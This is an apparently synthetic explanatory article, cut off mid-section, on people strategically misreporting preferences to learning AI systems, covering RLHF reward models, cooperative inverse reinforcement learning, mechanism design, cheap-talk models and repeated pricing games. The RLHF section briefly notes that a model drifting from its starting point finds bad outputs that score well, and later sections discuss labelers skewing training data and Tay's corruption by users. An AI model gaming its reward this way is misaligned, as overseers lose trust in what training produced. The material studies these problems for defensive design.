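# Strategic misreporting of preferences to a learning AI system

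## Why a person might not teach an AI honestly

Many AI systems learn what people want from what they do, such as the tasks they demonstrate, the answers they rate, and the videos they watch. Strategic misreporting means giving such a system demonstrations or feedback that differ from one's true preferences in order to change what it learns. Research on it draws on machine learning and on mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to write rules for people who have private information and their own interests.

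A woman browsing Instagram comes to a cat video that she would enjoy, but she scrolls past because she believes watching it would fill her feed with cats, and she likes most other videos better. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to distinguish a naive user, who does whatever benefits her most right now, from a strategic one, who chooses the behavior that benefits her most over the whole run of recommendations, given what she believes about the algorithm. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the cat video is worth 1 to her, and each of the next ten videos is worth 2 if the feed stays varied and 1 if it turns to cats. Watching brings 1 + 10 = 11 and skipping brings 0 + 20 = 20, so she skips the video, though she would watch it if no others were coming.

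How she misleads the algorithm also depends on what she thinks it tracks. She cuts the video short if she thinks it tracks viewing time, but watches to the end and withholds the like if she thinks it tracks only likes. This behavior is common enough to matter, since nearly half of the people Cen and colleagues surveyed reported strategizing on real platforms.

### How a system learns preferences

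The feed learns from ordinary choices, while a robot may learn from demonstrations. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes a person (the demonstrator) doing a task and computes a reward function, a score for each state and action, that would make the observed behavior the best available. Many versions assume only that the demonstrator takes better actions more often than worse ones.

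Developers of language models rely heavily on comparisons. A labeler sees two outputs and says which is better, and the developer fits a reward model, a function that scores outputs by how much people like them. The usual link between scores and labels is the Bradley–Terry model. If outputs $A$ and $B$ have rewards $r(A)$ and $r(B)$, the labeler prefers $A$ with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}.$$

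When two options have equal rewards, the formula gives a labeler a 50% chance of picking each. A reward gap of 1 gives a 73% chance of picking the higher-reward option, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training finds the rewards that make the recorded labels most probable. Only the gaps matter, because adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change the probabilities. Training therefore infers how strongly a labeler prefers an option from how often she picks it. A labeler whose true gap is 1 can report a gap of 3 by picking her favorite 95% of the time instead of 73%.

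Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses this reward model to train a language model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes the standard pipeline. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good example answers. They then collect comparisons of its outputs and fit the reward model to them. Finally, they train the language model to earn a high reward, minus a penalty that grows as it drifts away from the fine-tuned starting point. The penalty is needed because a model that drifts too far finds bad outputs that score well. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, fits the language model directly to the comparisons without a separate reward model, but it keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption.

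In their basic form, all of these methods assume that a person's behavior depends only on the person and the content. They don't account for someone who acts with the learner in mind.

### When the human and the machine share a payoff

Thinking about the learner does no harm in one setting. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined a game between a human and a robot that researchers also call an assistance game. A parameter $\theta$ fixes what the human values. The human knows $\theta$, while the robot starts with only a probability distribution over its possible values. In each round, both players observe the state of the world, act, see each other's actions, and receive the same reward, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$.

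A human has no motive to mislead a robot that shares her payoff. If the robot knew her preferences, $\theta$, it would act as she wants. A false belief about $\theta$ can only make its choices worse for her.

A person may still act against her own preference when teaching a robot, because doing so can lead the robot to a result she values more. In the paper's example, a human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the human and a staple is worth $1 - \theta$. She makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta = 0.49$, so she slightly prefers staples. Working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But if the robot assumes she is simply making what she values most, two staples would lead it to infer that $\theta$ is below one half, estimate it at the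 average of 0.25, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, so she loses 0.02 on her own items but gains 4.1 on the robot's.

In the optimal equilibrium, she makes one of each whenever $\theta$ lies between 41/92 and 51/92. At the lower limit, two staples followed by 90 more are worth $92(1 - \theta) = 51$, the same as she gets by making one of each.

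Her demonstration departs from what she would do alone, yet it leaves the robot with a better estimate of what she wants, so unusual behavior is poor evidence of dishonesty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the same idea in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly drawn reward functions. The "expert" demonstrator went straight to the most valuable spot and stayed there. The "instructive" one visited both valuable areas, and the robot that had watched this demonstration did better afterwards. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) solved larger games of this type in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and again found that the human taught and the robot interpreted her actions as lessons.

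The cat video example is hard to classify as either teaching or misleading. The woman wants the platform to serve her better, and Cen and colleagues say that such users are trying to help the algorithm learn. But if the platform takes a skip to mean "does not like cats", it has learned something false, and predictions based on its data will be wrong about her as soon as the algorithm changes.

### Where the payoffs come apart

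The argument for honesty rests on the robot having the human's payoff and nobody else's. Real systems depart from that in three ways.

The AI may serve its maker rather than the person teaching it. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that learned to converse from the tweets people sent it. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) point out in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* that Tay's creators mainly wanted it to imitate a normal person, while its users mainly wanted entertainment. When a system pursues a company's goal, the company can also use a person's true preferences against her. For example, a shopper has reason to look indifferent if eager clicks might lead to a higher price next week.

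When an AI serves several people at once, it aims for some compromise, such as maximizing the sum of their payoffs, but each person still wants her own payoff to be as high as possible. Fickinger and colleagues observe that the game is then no longer fully cooperative. A person can exaggerate her preferences to move the compromise closer to what she wants.

A person may also misreport because they care how the AI treats others. A paid labeler may never use the model she helps train and still have strong views about what it should tell people. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of labelers who misreport to reinforce narratives they favor. The paper's framework allows for this motive because a labeler's utility depends on the trained model's behavior across all prompts, no matter who wrote them.

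Much bad feedback has none of these motives. The most common kind is error, which the Bradley–Terry model already allows for. When two outputs differ in reward by 1, an honest labeler picks the worse one 27% of the time. Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore define misreporting in terms of the probabilities of a labeler's answers. An honest labeler answers according to her true reward parameter $\theta^*$, mistakes included, and a strategic one answers as though she had some other parameter $\tilde\theta$, chosen for its effect on the trained model.

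Unstable opinion is different again. Someone torn between junk and healthy content sends contradictory signals without any plan behind them.

Sabotage is harder to distinguish from strategic misreporting. Work on adversarial corruption usually assumes that an attacker has altered some fraction of the data, without considering the attacker's goal. Pranksters had the chatbot Tay making racist remarks within 24 hours of its release. Fickinger and colleagues treat them as users who sent extreme inputs because they wanted offensive entertainment, but people who wanted only to wreck the product could have sent the same tweets. The motive matters because it determines which remedies can work. Rewarding honesty will not correct a tired labeler's mistakes, and it may not deter someone who benefits from the damage itself.

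### Two people and one setting

In a simple example, Ana and Ben share an assistant whose replies range from 0 (terse) to 10 (long). Ana's ideal length is 4 and Ben's is 8, and each is worse off the further the actual length is from their ideal, by exactly that distance. Each reports a number, and the training rule, the fixed procedure that turns reports into a trained system, sets the length to the average of the two.

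If both are honest, the setting is 6. If Ana instead reports 0 while Ben reports 8, she gets exactly the 4 she wants. Ben can then report 10, which raises the setting to 5. At that point neither can gain by changing their report alone, a situation economists call a Nash equilibrium. The reports are now nearly useless as information, because a pair who wanted 4.9 and 5.1 would also send 0 and 10.

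Ana's best report under averaging depends on Ben's. A dominant strategy is a report that does at least as well as any other no matter what the other people report, and a rule is strategyproof when honesty is a dominant strategy for everyone. The rule "use the lower of the two reports" is strategyproof. Whoever has the lower ideal gets it exactly by telling the truth, and the other person can change the setting only by pulling it down further, away from what they want. Ben could report 10 instead of 8 and lose nothing, but he cannot gain. The drawback is that the rule always favors people who like short replies.

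A mechanism is a training rule together with any payments, announced before anyone reports. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, repeat a common description of mechanism design as "inverse game theory": the designer starts from the outcome she wants and looks for a game whose players will produce it. They also give a convenient measure of how far a mechanism is from strategyproof, which they call regret:

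$$\text{Regret}_i = \max_{\hat v_i}\, u_i(\hat v_i, v_{-i}) - u_i(v_i, v_{-i}).$$

Here $u_i$ is person $i$'s utility, $v_i$ her true preference, $\hat v_i$ any report she might make instead, and $v_{-i}$ the reports of everyone else. Under averaging, Ana's regret is 2 when Ben is honest. A strategyproof mechanism has zero regret for every person and every set of reports, and an approximately strategyproof one keeps regret below a small stated amount. Regret is harder to measure than to define. An and Du warn that when a program searches for the most profitable lie, a weak search misses profitable lies and makes the mechanism look safer than it is.

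### The revelation principle and what it assumes

In 1972, Leonid Hurwicz introduced incentive compatibility, the idea that honesty should be in each participant's interest. The revelation principle followed later that decade. It holds that for any outcome a mechanism produces in equilibrium, even if participants lie, some other mechanism produces the same outcome with everyone reporting truthfully. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* on mechanism design describes the principle as a great simplification of the field.

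The proof constructs a machine that takes people's true preferences and converts them into the false reports they would have made under the old rule. Suppose Ana and Ben know that their ideals lie on opposite sides of 5. Under averaging, they report 0 and 10. The new machine takes their ideals, turns any number below 5 into 0 and any number above 5 into 10, and averages the results. Neither can gain by lying now, and the setting is still 5. The principle makes the reports truthful without improving the outcome. It lets a designer consider only mechanisms under which people report honestly, without missing any achievable outcome.

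That holds only under conditions, and the main ways of dealing with strategic misreporting differ in which condition they change.

In the standard mechanism, honest reports reveal everyone's preferences to the designer, so she must commit to using that knowledge only as her announced rule allows. *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment* (Doval and Skreta, 2018) explains that a person may have reason to misreport when the designer cannot make that commitment. In cheap talk, there is no commitment at all. A person sends a message, which carries no penalty in itself, and the AI then does whatever suits its own goal.

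Repetition weakens commitment more gradually. A designer may be bound by today's rule but free to write a new one tomorrow, using what people honestly reported today. Doval and Skreta's solution is to make what the designer learns part of the design. A person reports truthfully and privately to the mechanism, which passes on only a belief about her, as vague as the design requires. For example, if Ana reports 4, the designer might learn only that her answer is probably below 5.

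The revelation principle also assumes that people lose nothing by lying and that anyone can pass for anyone else. Kephart and Conitzer (2021), in *The Revelation Principle for Mechanism Design with Signaling Costs*, work out when the principle holds without these assumptions, and often it does not. For example, if beginners can pass for intermediates but not for experts, and intermediates can pass for experts, a prize for everyone who claims to be an expert will go to intermediates and experts but not to beginners. No rule under which everyone reports honestly can do this, because beginners would claim to be intermediates to get the prize. But the designer can also benefit when lying hurts the liar. Fickinger and colleagues study demonstrators who are affected by the results of their own demonstrations, and so are directly harmed by misleading ones. They show that these demonstrators are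 honest once those results carry enough weight.

The last condition concerns payment, because the honest version of a mechanism may need charges that the original did not have. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) analyzes a principal who scores people's reports and uses them to decide whether to approve or refuse. A fixed charge on approval would make truthful reporting optimal. Without it, reports stay honest only if the approval rule ignores them, so a principal who uses reports to screen people gets inflated ones. AI training can also use payments to encourage honesty, by charging people for their influence on a model or rewarding labelers for accuracy. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider such payments often impractical, and their own payment-free method is only approximately strategyproof.

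## Cheap talk: one person reporting to an AI with a different goal

In cheap talk, the AI makes no commitment about how it will use a report, but a person can still sometimes convey part of what she knows. Crawford and Sobel (1982) pioneered the study of cheap talk in *Strategic Information Transmission* and worked out how much a sender can convey. In their model, the sender knows something that the receiver doesn't, and the receiver takes an action that affects them both. The mathematics is the same if the sender is a person and the receiver is an AI that learns from her.

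Suppose a tutoring program asks a student how much help she needs and then sets the level of help, $y$. Her true need, $t$, lies between 0 and 1. Only she knows it, and the program starts by treating every value as equally likely. The program's goal is to match help to need. The student wants slightly more help than she needs, by a fixed amount $b$ that both sides know. Each side loses the square of the distance between the actual level and its ideal:

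$$L_{\text{AI}} = (y-t)^2, \qquad L_{\text{human}} = (y-t-b)^2.$$

Both sides want needier students to get more help but disagree only about how much. With squared losses, the program does best by setting $y$ to the average need of the students who send a given report.

Suppose every student reports her true need and the program takes the reports at face value. If $b = 0.05$, a student who needs 0.40 can report 0.45 and get what she wants. The program could subtract 0.05 from every report, but then she would report 0.50. Whatever the program subtracts, she gains by adding it back, so full honesty is not an equilibrium for any $b$ above zero.

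The other extreme is an equilibrium that economists call babbling. The student's report carries no information, so the program ignores it and always sets the help at 0.5. Because the program ignores her report, the student gains nothing by making it informative. Babbling is an equilibrium for every value of $b$, including zero, where both sides would be better off with honest reports.

### Why a report can only reveal an interval

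Suppose the program responds to one report with a level of 0.3 and to another with 0.7. A student picks whichever level is closer to her ideal, $t + b$. With $b = 0.05$, students who need more than 0.45 choose the report that brings 0.7, and those who need less choose the other. The same reasoning applies to any two levels, so the needs of the students who get a given level always form an unbroken interval. The program can therefore learn from a report only which interval the student's need falls in.

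The intervals can't be arbitrarily small either. A student on the boundary between two intervals must be indifferent between the two levels of help, so her ideal lies halfway between them. The lower level is the average of an interval that ends at her need, $t$, so it is more than $b$ below her ideal of $t + b$. The upper level must be equally far above her ideal. Neighboring levels are therefore more than $2b$ apart, and only a limited number fit between 0 and 1.

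The boundary condition also fixes the lengths of the intervals. If the interval below the boundary has length $\ell_j$ and the one above has length $\ell_{j+1}$, the program responds with their midpoints, $t - \ell_j/2$ and $t + \ell_{j+1}/2$. Setting the average of these equal to the student's ideal gives

$$t + \frac{\ell_{j+1} - \ell_j}{4} = t + b, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \ell_{j+1} = \ell_j + 4b.$$

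Each interval is $4b$ longer than the one below it. The reason, according to a lecture published by MIT OpenCourseWare, is that a student on the boundary between two equally long intervals would always claim to be in the higher one. Lengthening the upper interval moves its midpoint further from her, until the excess help from the higher claim equals the shortfall from the lower one.

With $N$ intervals, the lengths must add up to 1:

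$$N\ell_1 + 2N(N-1)b = 1.$$

The first interval has a positive length only if $2N(N-1)b < 1$. Two intervals therefore require $b$ below 1/4, three require $b$ below 1/12, and four require $b$ below 1/24. Once $b$ reaches 1/4, babbling is the only equilibrium. Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the original proof that interval equilibria exist, but their corrected proof shows that the theorem holds.

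### A student who wants 0.05 too much

When $b = 0.05$, the expression $2N(N-1)b$ is 0.6 for three intervals and 1.2 for four, so there can be at most three. Their lengths are 0.133, 0.333 and 0.533, with cuts at 0.133 and 0.467. The program gives help of 0.067, 0.300 or 0.733. A student who needs 0.50 gets the same help as one who needs 1. Reports of low need are more precise, since students who want extra help have little reason to fake them.

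Within an interval of length $\ell$, the program's average squared error is $\ell^2/12$. Weighting each interval by the share of students in it gives an expected loss of about 0.0159. The loss would be 0.0833 with no report and zero with full honesty. Another equilibrium has two intervals, cut at 0.4, and a loss of 0.0233. Counting babbling, the same preferences allow three outcomes, and the basic model doesn't determine which one occurs. *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2003) adds a second kind of message that slightly lowers the sender's payoff if falsified. This gives a reason to expect the more informative outcomes.

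The student is worse off too. In each equilibrium, her expected loss is the program's loss plus $b^2$, which is 0.0025 here. The program sets each level of help at the average need of the students who receive it, so exaggeration makes the help less accurate without raising the average amount. With three intervals, her expected loss is 0.0184, compared with 0.0025 if all students were honest and the program believed them. She would therefore promise to be honest before learning her own need, but would have a reason to break that promise once she knew it.

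### What a binding promise changes

Now suppose the program binds itself in advance to give the student whatever she asks for, up to a cap of $1 - b$, or 0.95. She asks for $t + b$ and gets it as long as she needs no more than 0.90. The program gives these students 0.05 too much, and gives everyone else 0.95. Its expected loss falls to

$$b^2 - \tfrac{4}{3}b^3 \approx 0.0023.$$

This is the best possible cap, because 0.95 is the average need of the students it affects. The table compares the outcomes for $b = 0.05$.

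| Arrangement | AI's expected loss | Student's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Babbling | 0.0833 | 0.0858 |
| Two intervals | 0.0233 | 0.0258 |
| Three intervals | 0.0159 | 0.0184 |
| Student binds herself to honesty | 0 | 0.0025 |
| AI binds itself to follow requests up to 0.95 | 0.0023 | 0.0003 |

Nearly all the benefit comes from the program's promise not to second-guess the student, since a program that promised to grant every request, with no cap, would lose 0.0025. The promise helps even when cheap talk conveys nothing. At $b = 0.3$, babbling is the only equilibrium without commitment, yet a program that commits to following requests up to a cap of 0.7 cuts its expected loss from 0.0833 to 0.054. The committed rule is also strategyproof, because the student can't do better than ask for the level she wants.

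It is harder for the sender to commit, since the student would have to do so before she knew what she wanted to say. Experimenters can impose commitment in a laboratory. In slides on one such experiment, Frechette (2017) reported that commitment made senders' unverifiable messages more informative and that senders learned to exploit it, but that they still conveyed less information than the theory predicts.

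### A published rule that the developer can change

Suppose the tutoring company publishes the rule with the 0.95 cap, and students believe it. The company can then work out almost every student's true need by subtracting 0.05 from the request. Retraining the program on those needs would cut its loss from 0.0023 to almost nothing. But students who foresee this will ask for more than they want, the company will subtract more, and both sides will again be playing the cheap talk game, with at most three intervals. A published rule therefore works as a commitment only if people expect it to still apply when their reports take effect.

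Retraining gives the company a one-time gain of 0.0023 per report. If students then stop believing its announcements, its loss on each later report rises by about 0.0136, from 0.0023 to 0.0159. A company that needs new reports from people who remember what happened therefore has good reason to keep its word, though repeated interaction also gives those people new reasons to hide their preferences. This reason to keep its word disappears if the company gathers a single dataset and never returns to the same labelers. Such a company could still make its promise credible by giving up the means to break it, similar to how Doval and Skreta's mechanisms limit what the designer learns. For example, the program could apply each request on the student's own device and never send it to the company.

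Labelers who train language models are in a weaker position than this student, who can ask for 0.45 and see whether she gets it. A labeler who knows the published procedure still can't tell how much her answers changed the result, or whether the developer later discarded them or trained the model further on something else. An announced procedure is itself cheap talk if nobody can check whether it was followed and there is no penalty for departing from it.

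### What senders do in the laboratory

The equilibrium analysis assumes that people work out their best replies exactly. Cai and Wang (2003) tested this assumption with students at the University of California, Los Angeles, in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, an early version of Cai and Wang (2006). In each round, a computer drew one of the numbers 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 and showed it to the sender. The sender sent a number to the receiver, who then chose an action from 1 to 9. Receivers earned most when the action matched the true number, and senders earned most when the action exceeded the true number by $d$. Everyone knew the payoffs, and no two people played each other more than once.

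Honesty can be an equilibrium in this game when $d$ is small, because the true numbers are two apart. If a sender with $d = 0.5$ claims the next number up, the action is 1.5 above her ideal; if she tells the truth, it is only 0.5 below. The theory predicts full honesty at $d = 0.5$, vaguer messages at 1.2, still vaguer ones at 2, and babbling at 4.

| $d$ | Correlation of true number and message: predicted | Actual | Correlation of true number and action: predicted | Actual | Receiver's payoff: predicted | Actual |
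|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 110.0 | 101.8 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 95.4 | 93.5 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 87.4 | 83.7 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.39 | 0 | 0.21 | 71.6 | 65.8 |

Messages grew less informative as preferences diverged, as the theory predicts. But except at $d = 0.5$, they conveyed more information than any equilibrium allows, which economists call overcommunication. The evidence is most limited for the two smaller preference gaps, with 70 observations each, compared with 580 at $d = 4$.

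More informative messages did not make receivers better off. At $d = 4$, receivers averaged 65.8 points, but they could have expected about 71.6 by ignoring every message and always choosing 5. They trusted the messages too much. When a sender with $d = 4$ sent a 5, the true number averaged 3.25, so a receiver had to discount the message to learn from it. An AI that takes feedback at face value could likewise do worse than it would with no feedback.

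Cai and Wang considered two explanations for overcommunication. In the first, people differ in how many steps ahead they think. Some senders tell the truth and some receivers believe them, while more sophisticated senders name the action they want and more sophisticated receivers subtract $d$ from what they hear. Cai and Wang could classify about 75% of their subjects in this way. According to Lafky, Lai and Lim, this produces overcommunication because each further step of reasoning removes only some of the original honesty, whereas an equilibrium removes all of it. In the second explanation, which also fitted the data fairly well, people judge one another correctly but make noisy choices.

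Cai and Wang found no clear learning over 31 rounds, which suggests that inexperience alone doesn't explain the honesty. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found similar overcommunication among Taiwanese subjects. Both experiments used small games with stated payoffs and a known conflict of interest, so they show how people reason in such games, not how often people mislead AI systems.

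### When the sender is a machine

Language models overcommunicate even more. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) had eight models act as sender and gave each a true value between 0 and 1, a bias $b$ and the payoff rule. They scored how much the messages revealed, from 0 for babbling to 1 for full revelation. At $b = 0.12$, where the most informative equilibrium has two intervals and scores 0.18, the seven models that reliably followed the required format averaged 0.82.

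The models mostly reported the true value plus $b$. A receiver who knows $b$ can subtract it, so the exaggeration gains the sender nothing. Telling the models to maximize their own payoff barely changed how much they revealed. The models with extended reasoning were able to be strategically vague, but didn't do it unprompted. When the researchers told them how many intervals the equilibrium had, they named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages.

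*The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) studies a sender that learns by trial and error using Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. The sender keeps a running estimate of the payoff from each message in each situation and favors the messages with the highest estimates. The receiver knows the sender's current habits and always gives the best reply. When the sender and receiver have the same goal, the sender develops an informative language even if it starts by babbling. In simulations with 21 possible values, it achieved at least 98% of the possible gain from communication.

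Calvano and colleagues proved that learning never settles on any equilibrium when the two players' goals differ by more than half the distance between neighboring values. By contrast, *Iteratively Stable Cheap Talk* (Gordon, 2011) showed that, under certain conditions, the equilibrium with the most intervals is stable when both players repeatedly give exact best replies. A Q-learner's continued experimenting is enough to upset the equilibrium.

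In simulations with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the Q-learning sender came to use the same message for all the highest values. It revealed almost everything about lower values, but the meanings of its messages kept changing. A sender with a low value learns to use the message for the next value up, the receiver discounts that message, and the sender switches to a higher one. Eventually the message that once meant the lowest value falls out of use and the receiver treats it as uninformative, so a sender with a middling value adopts it and the cycle continues. Both sides did better on average than in the best equilibrium that Crawford and Sobel's theory allows.

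This result offers some hope for human feedback, since people who adjust their clicks by trial and error may resemble a Q-learner more than the ideal sender of economic theory. But the result depends on a receiver that keeps up with every change in the sender's language. A developer that retrains its model every few months adapts more slowly than its users, and Calvano and colleagues conjecture that a slow receiver would learn less.

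### Prompting as cheap talk

None of these papers analyzes a person misreporting to an AI. Crawford and Sobel solved the general game. Calvano and colleagues proved which of the game's equilibria a learning algorithm can reach as the sender. Hasani Balyani and colleagues measured language models against the known solution.

Other work on AI uses the term "cheap talk" without the accompanying analysis. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) let pairs of language models exchange a sentence before each round of games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. The models then changed their actions between rounds 19% of the time, compared with 64% without messages. These messages are cheap talk because they are not binding, but the models announce intentions rather than report private preferences, and the paper does not solve for an equilibrium.

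Mguni, Ma and Wang (2026) make the human the sender in *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers*. The user knows what task she wants done and describes it in a prompt. The system, whose objective may differ from hers, interprets the prompt and acts on it. They prove that some error remains however capable the model is, either because the prompt can't carry enough information or because safety rules exclude the answer the user wants. They use the cheap talk framework "without appealing to equilibrium assumptions", so they don't work out what a user whose goal conflicts with the system's would write.

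One of their examples shows what the strategic analysis would add. A patient rates her pain from 1 to 10, and the AI uses the rating to decide how strongly to treat her. If her true pain is a number between 0 and 1 and she rates it honestly, each rating covers a tenth of the range, and the AI's expected squared error is about 0.0008. Now suppose each patient wants treatment 0.01 stronger than the AI's ideal. If the AI assumes the ratings are honest, anyone whose pain is within 0.01 below a boundary gains by giving the next higher rating. Once the AI allows for this, Crawford and Sobel's condition permits at most seven intervals, the widest covering more than a quarter of the range. The expected squared error rises to 0.0033, about four times the error with honest ratings.

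## Hiding preferences from an AI that learns over many rounds

A patient who rates her pain for an AI only once has to consider only how it will respond to that rating. Someone who uses the same AI repeatedly has a further reason to mislead it, because what she reveals now can affect what it offers her later.

Suppose a pricing AI offers a shopper the same good in two rounds. She values it at 1, but the AI can't tell whether she values it at 1 or only 0.4. The first price is 0.7. If she buys, she gains 0.3, but her purchase reveals her value, so the AI charges 1 in the second round and she gains nothing more. If she refuses, the AI treats her as a low-value buyer and charges 0.4, so she gains 0.6. Let the discount factor $\gamma$ be what a gain of 1 in the next round is worth to her now. She refuses if $0.6\gamma > 0.3$, or $\gamma > 0.5$. Economists call this the ratchet effect. People hide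 that they would accept a worse deal because revealing it would get them that deal from then on.

An AI that anticipates the refusal does little better. If buyers of both kinds refuse at 0.7, a refusal carries no information. Suppose 30% of buyers have the high value. In the second round, the AI would earn 0.4 per buyer by charging 0.4 and an average of 0.3 by charging 1, so it charges 0.4. Its total over the two rounds is 0.4 per buyer, half of what it would have earned by charging 0.4 twice. A lower first price would persuade the high-value buyer to reveal herself, since with $\gamma = 0.9$ she would buy at anything up to 0.46. But at 0.46 the AI's average revenue over the two rounds would be 0.72, which is still less than the 0.8 it would earn by charging 0.4 twice.

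As in one-shot cheap talk, buyers have a reason to hide their preferences when the AI has made no binding promise about how it will learn. Patient buyers still have a reason to hide them even when it has made that promise.

### Buyers who refuse now to pay less later

Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013), in *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, studied a seller that announces its pricing algorithm in advance and a buyer who then buys or refuses in whatever pattern earns her the most. The problem comes from online advertising, where many auctions have a single bidder and the seller's revenue depends on the minimum price it sets. The same advertiser may want thousands of ad slots a day, so the seller can learn a lot from her choices and she has good reason to mislead it. The paper cites evidence that advertisers in search auctions bid strategically and that this reduced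 the sellers' revenue.

Standard learning algorithms do badly against such a buyer because they only guarantee nearly as much revenue as the best fixed price would have earned given how she behaved. If she refuses everything above one cent, the best fixed price is one cent, and a better algorithm only reaches that price sooner. Amin and colleagues instead compare the seller's revenue with what the best fixed price would have earned from an honest buyer. They call the seller's shortfall strategic regret. An and Du define regret differently, as a person's gain from lying.

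Reacting only slightly to each refusal can reduce this loss. In the paper's simplest algorithm, the price starts at 1, falls by a fixed percentage after every refusal and stays the same after every purchase. The table shows the results over a long series of rounds for a buyer who values the good at 1 and has a discount factor of 0.9.

| Price cut after each refusal | Times she refuses | Price she then pays | Refusals needed to bring the price down to 0.4 |
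|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 0.48 | 9 |
| 1% | 9 | 0.91 | 92 |
| 0.1% | 9 | 0.99 | 916 |

With 1% cuts, a tenth refusal would save her about 0.009 in every later round, worth 0.082 to her in total. Buying immediately gains her 0.086, so she stops refusing. The last column shows how long this protection delays a sale if the buyer really values the good at 0.4. With 0.1% cuts, the seller makes no sale for more than 900 rounds.

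The seller is less protected against a patient buyer. With price cuts of 1% and a discount factor of 0.99, the high-value buyer refuses 69 times and gets the price down to 0.50. Amin and colleagues measure her patience by an effective horizon, $T_\gamma = 1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots$, which is about 10 rounds at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$. If the seller chooses the size of the cut to suit the number of rounds, $T$, its total loss grows no faster than $T_\gamma\sqrt{T}$. For any fixed discount factor below 1, the loss per round therefore shrinks toward zero as $T$ grows.

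Their other algorithm is for buyers whose value varies at random between rounds. In each phase, it tries each possible price many times and then charges the most profitable one for the rest of the phase. The buyer has no reason to lie once the trial is over, because her choices no longer affect any price. During the trial she must give up good purchases to mislead the seller, and a longer trial makes her give up more.

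Every algorithm needs the buyer to be impatient. For any algorithm the seller announces, some buyer will cost the seller at least $T_\gamma/12$ in revenue. If she doesn't discount, $T_\gamma$ equals $T$, and the seller loses a fixed share of its revenue however long it learns. The proof averages an algorithm's behavior toward a given buyer across all rounds, which turns the series into a single offer that she has no reason to answer falsely. Against a fully patient buyer, the seller can therefore do no better than to repeat a one-time sale and ignore her history.

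*Learning from Manipulable Signals* (2020) finds a similar limit in a model where an agent can inflate his measured performance at some loss to himself. When he is very patient, a principal who can't commit to ignore what she learns learns nothing useful. The paper suggests that some noise in the measurements may help her, because very precise monitoring encourages him to inflate them more.

### Imitating someone else

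An AI can adapt more than prices to what it learns about a person. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds to it. In *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games*, Gan, Xu and colleagues (2019) consider a leader that tries to learn the follower's payoffs from his responses, and a follower who responds as though he had someone else's payoffs.

In their main example, a ranger patrols one of two conservation areas and a poacher raids one. The poacher loses 1 if caught. A successful raid is worth 1 in either area to a type B poacher, while type A gets 3 in area 1 and 1/3 in area 2. The types are equally likely. If the ranger knew she faced type A, she would patrol area 1 three-quarters of the time, and he would average zero in either area. Against type B, she would divide her time equally. A type A poacher who acts like type B therefore faces the equal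 split, raids area 1 and averages $\frac12(-1) + \frac12(3) = 1$.

The ranger can prevent this with almost no loss. She tilts the equal split for type B very slightly toward area 1, so that a real type B prefers to raid area 2. A type A poacher can get type B's treatment only by copying its behavior, so he would have to raid area 2 as well, where he loses 1/3 on average. He does better by acting as himself, and the ranger's average payoff rises from 0 to 0.2475.

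Such policies are hard to find in general, and Gan and colleagues proved that even a good approximation can be computationally intractable. The problem becomes tractable if the leader may choose at random among strategies and must make honesty the follower's best choice. The same researchers also found games in which a leader who ignores deception loses almost everything, and a prisoner's dilemma in which deception helps both sides. A follower who pretends to enjoy cooperating makes it safe for the leader to cooperate, so both avoid mutual defection.

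Without a countermeasure, a defender can gain nothing from learning about a manipulative attacker. Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract*, found that such an attacker normally leads the defender to a maximin strategy, the one with the best worst case. The defender could have computed that strategy without knowing anything about the attacker. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (2020) treats the follower's choice of which payoffs to fake as an optimization problem.

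### How delay lowers the gain from lying

In *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022) give a remedy in which the learner waits before it acts on what it observes. The remedy applies to pricing, security patrols and other games of this kind.

Suppose each round is worth between 0 and 1 to a person, and the AI doesn't use any of her choices until $D$ rounds later. A lie today then changes nothing for the next $D - 1$ rounds. At most, it raises her payoff from 0 to 1 in every round after that. Discounted to the present, the whole gain is no more than

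$$\gamma^D + \gamma^{D+1} + \gamma^{D+2} + \dots = \frac{\gamma^D}{1-\gamma}.$$

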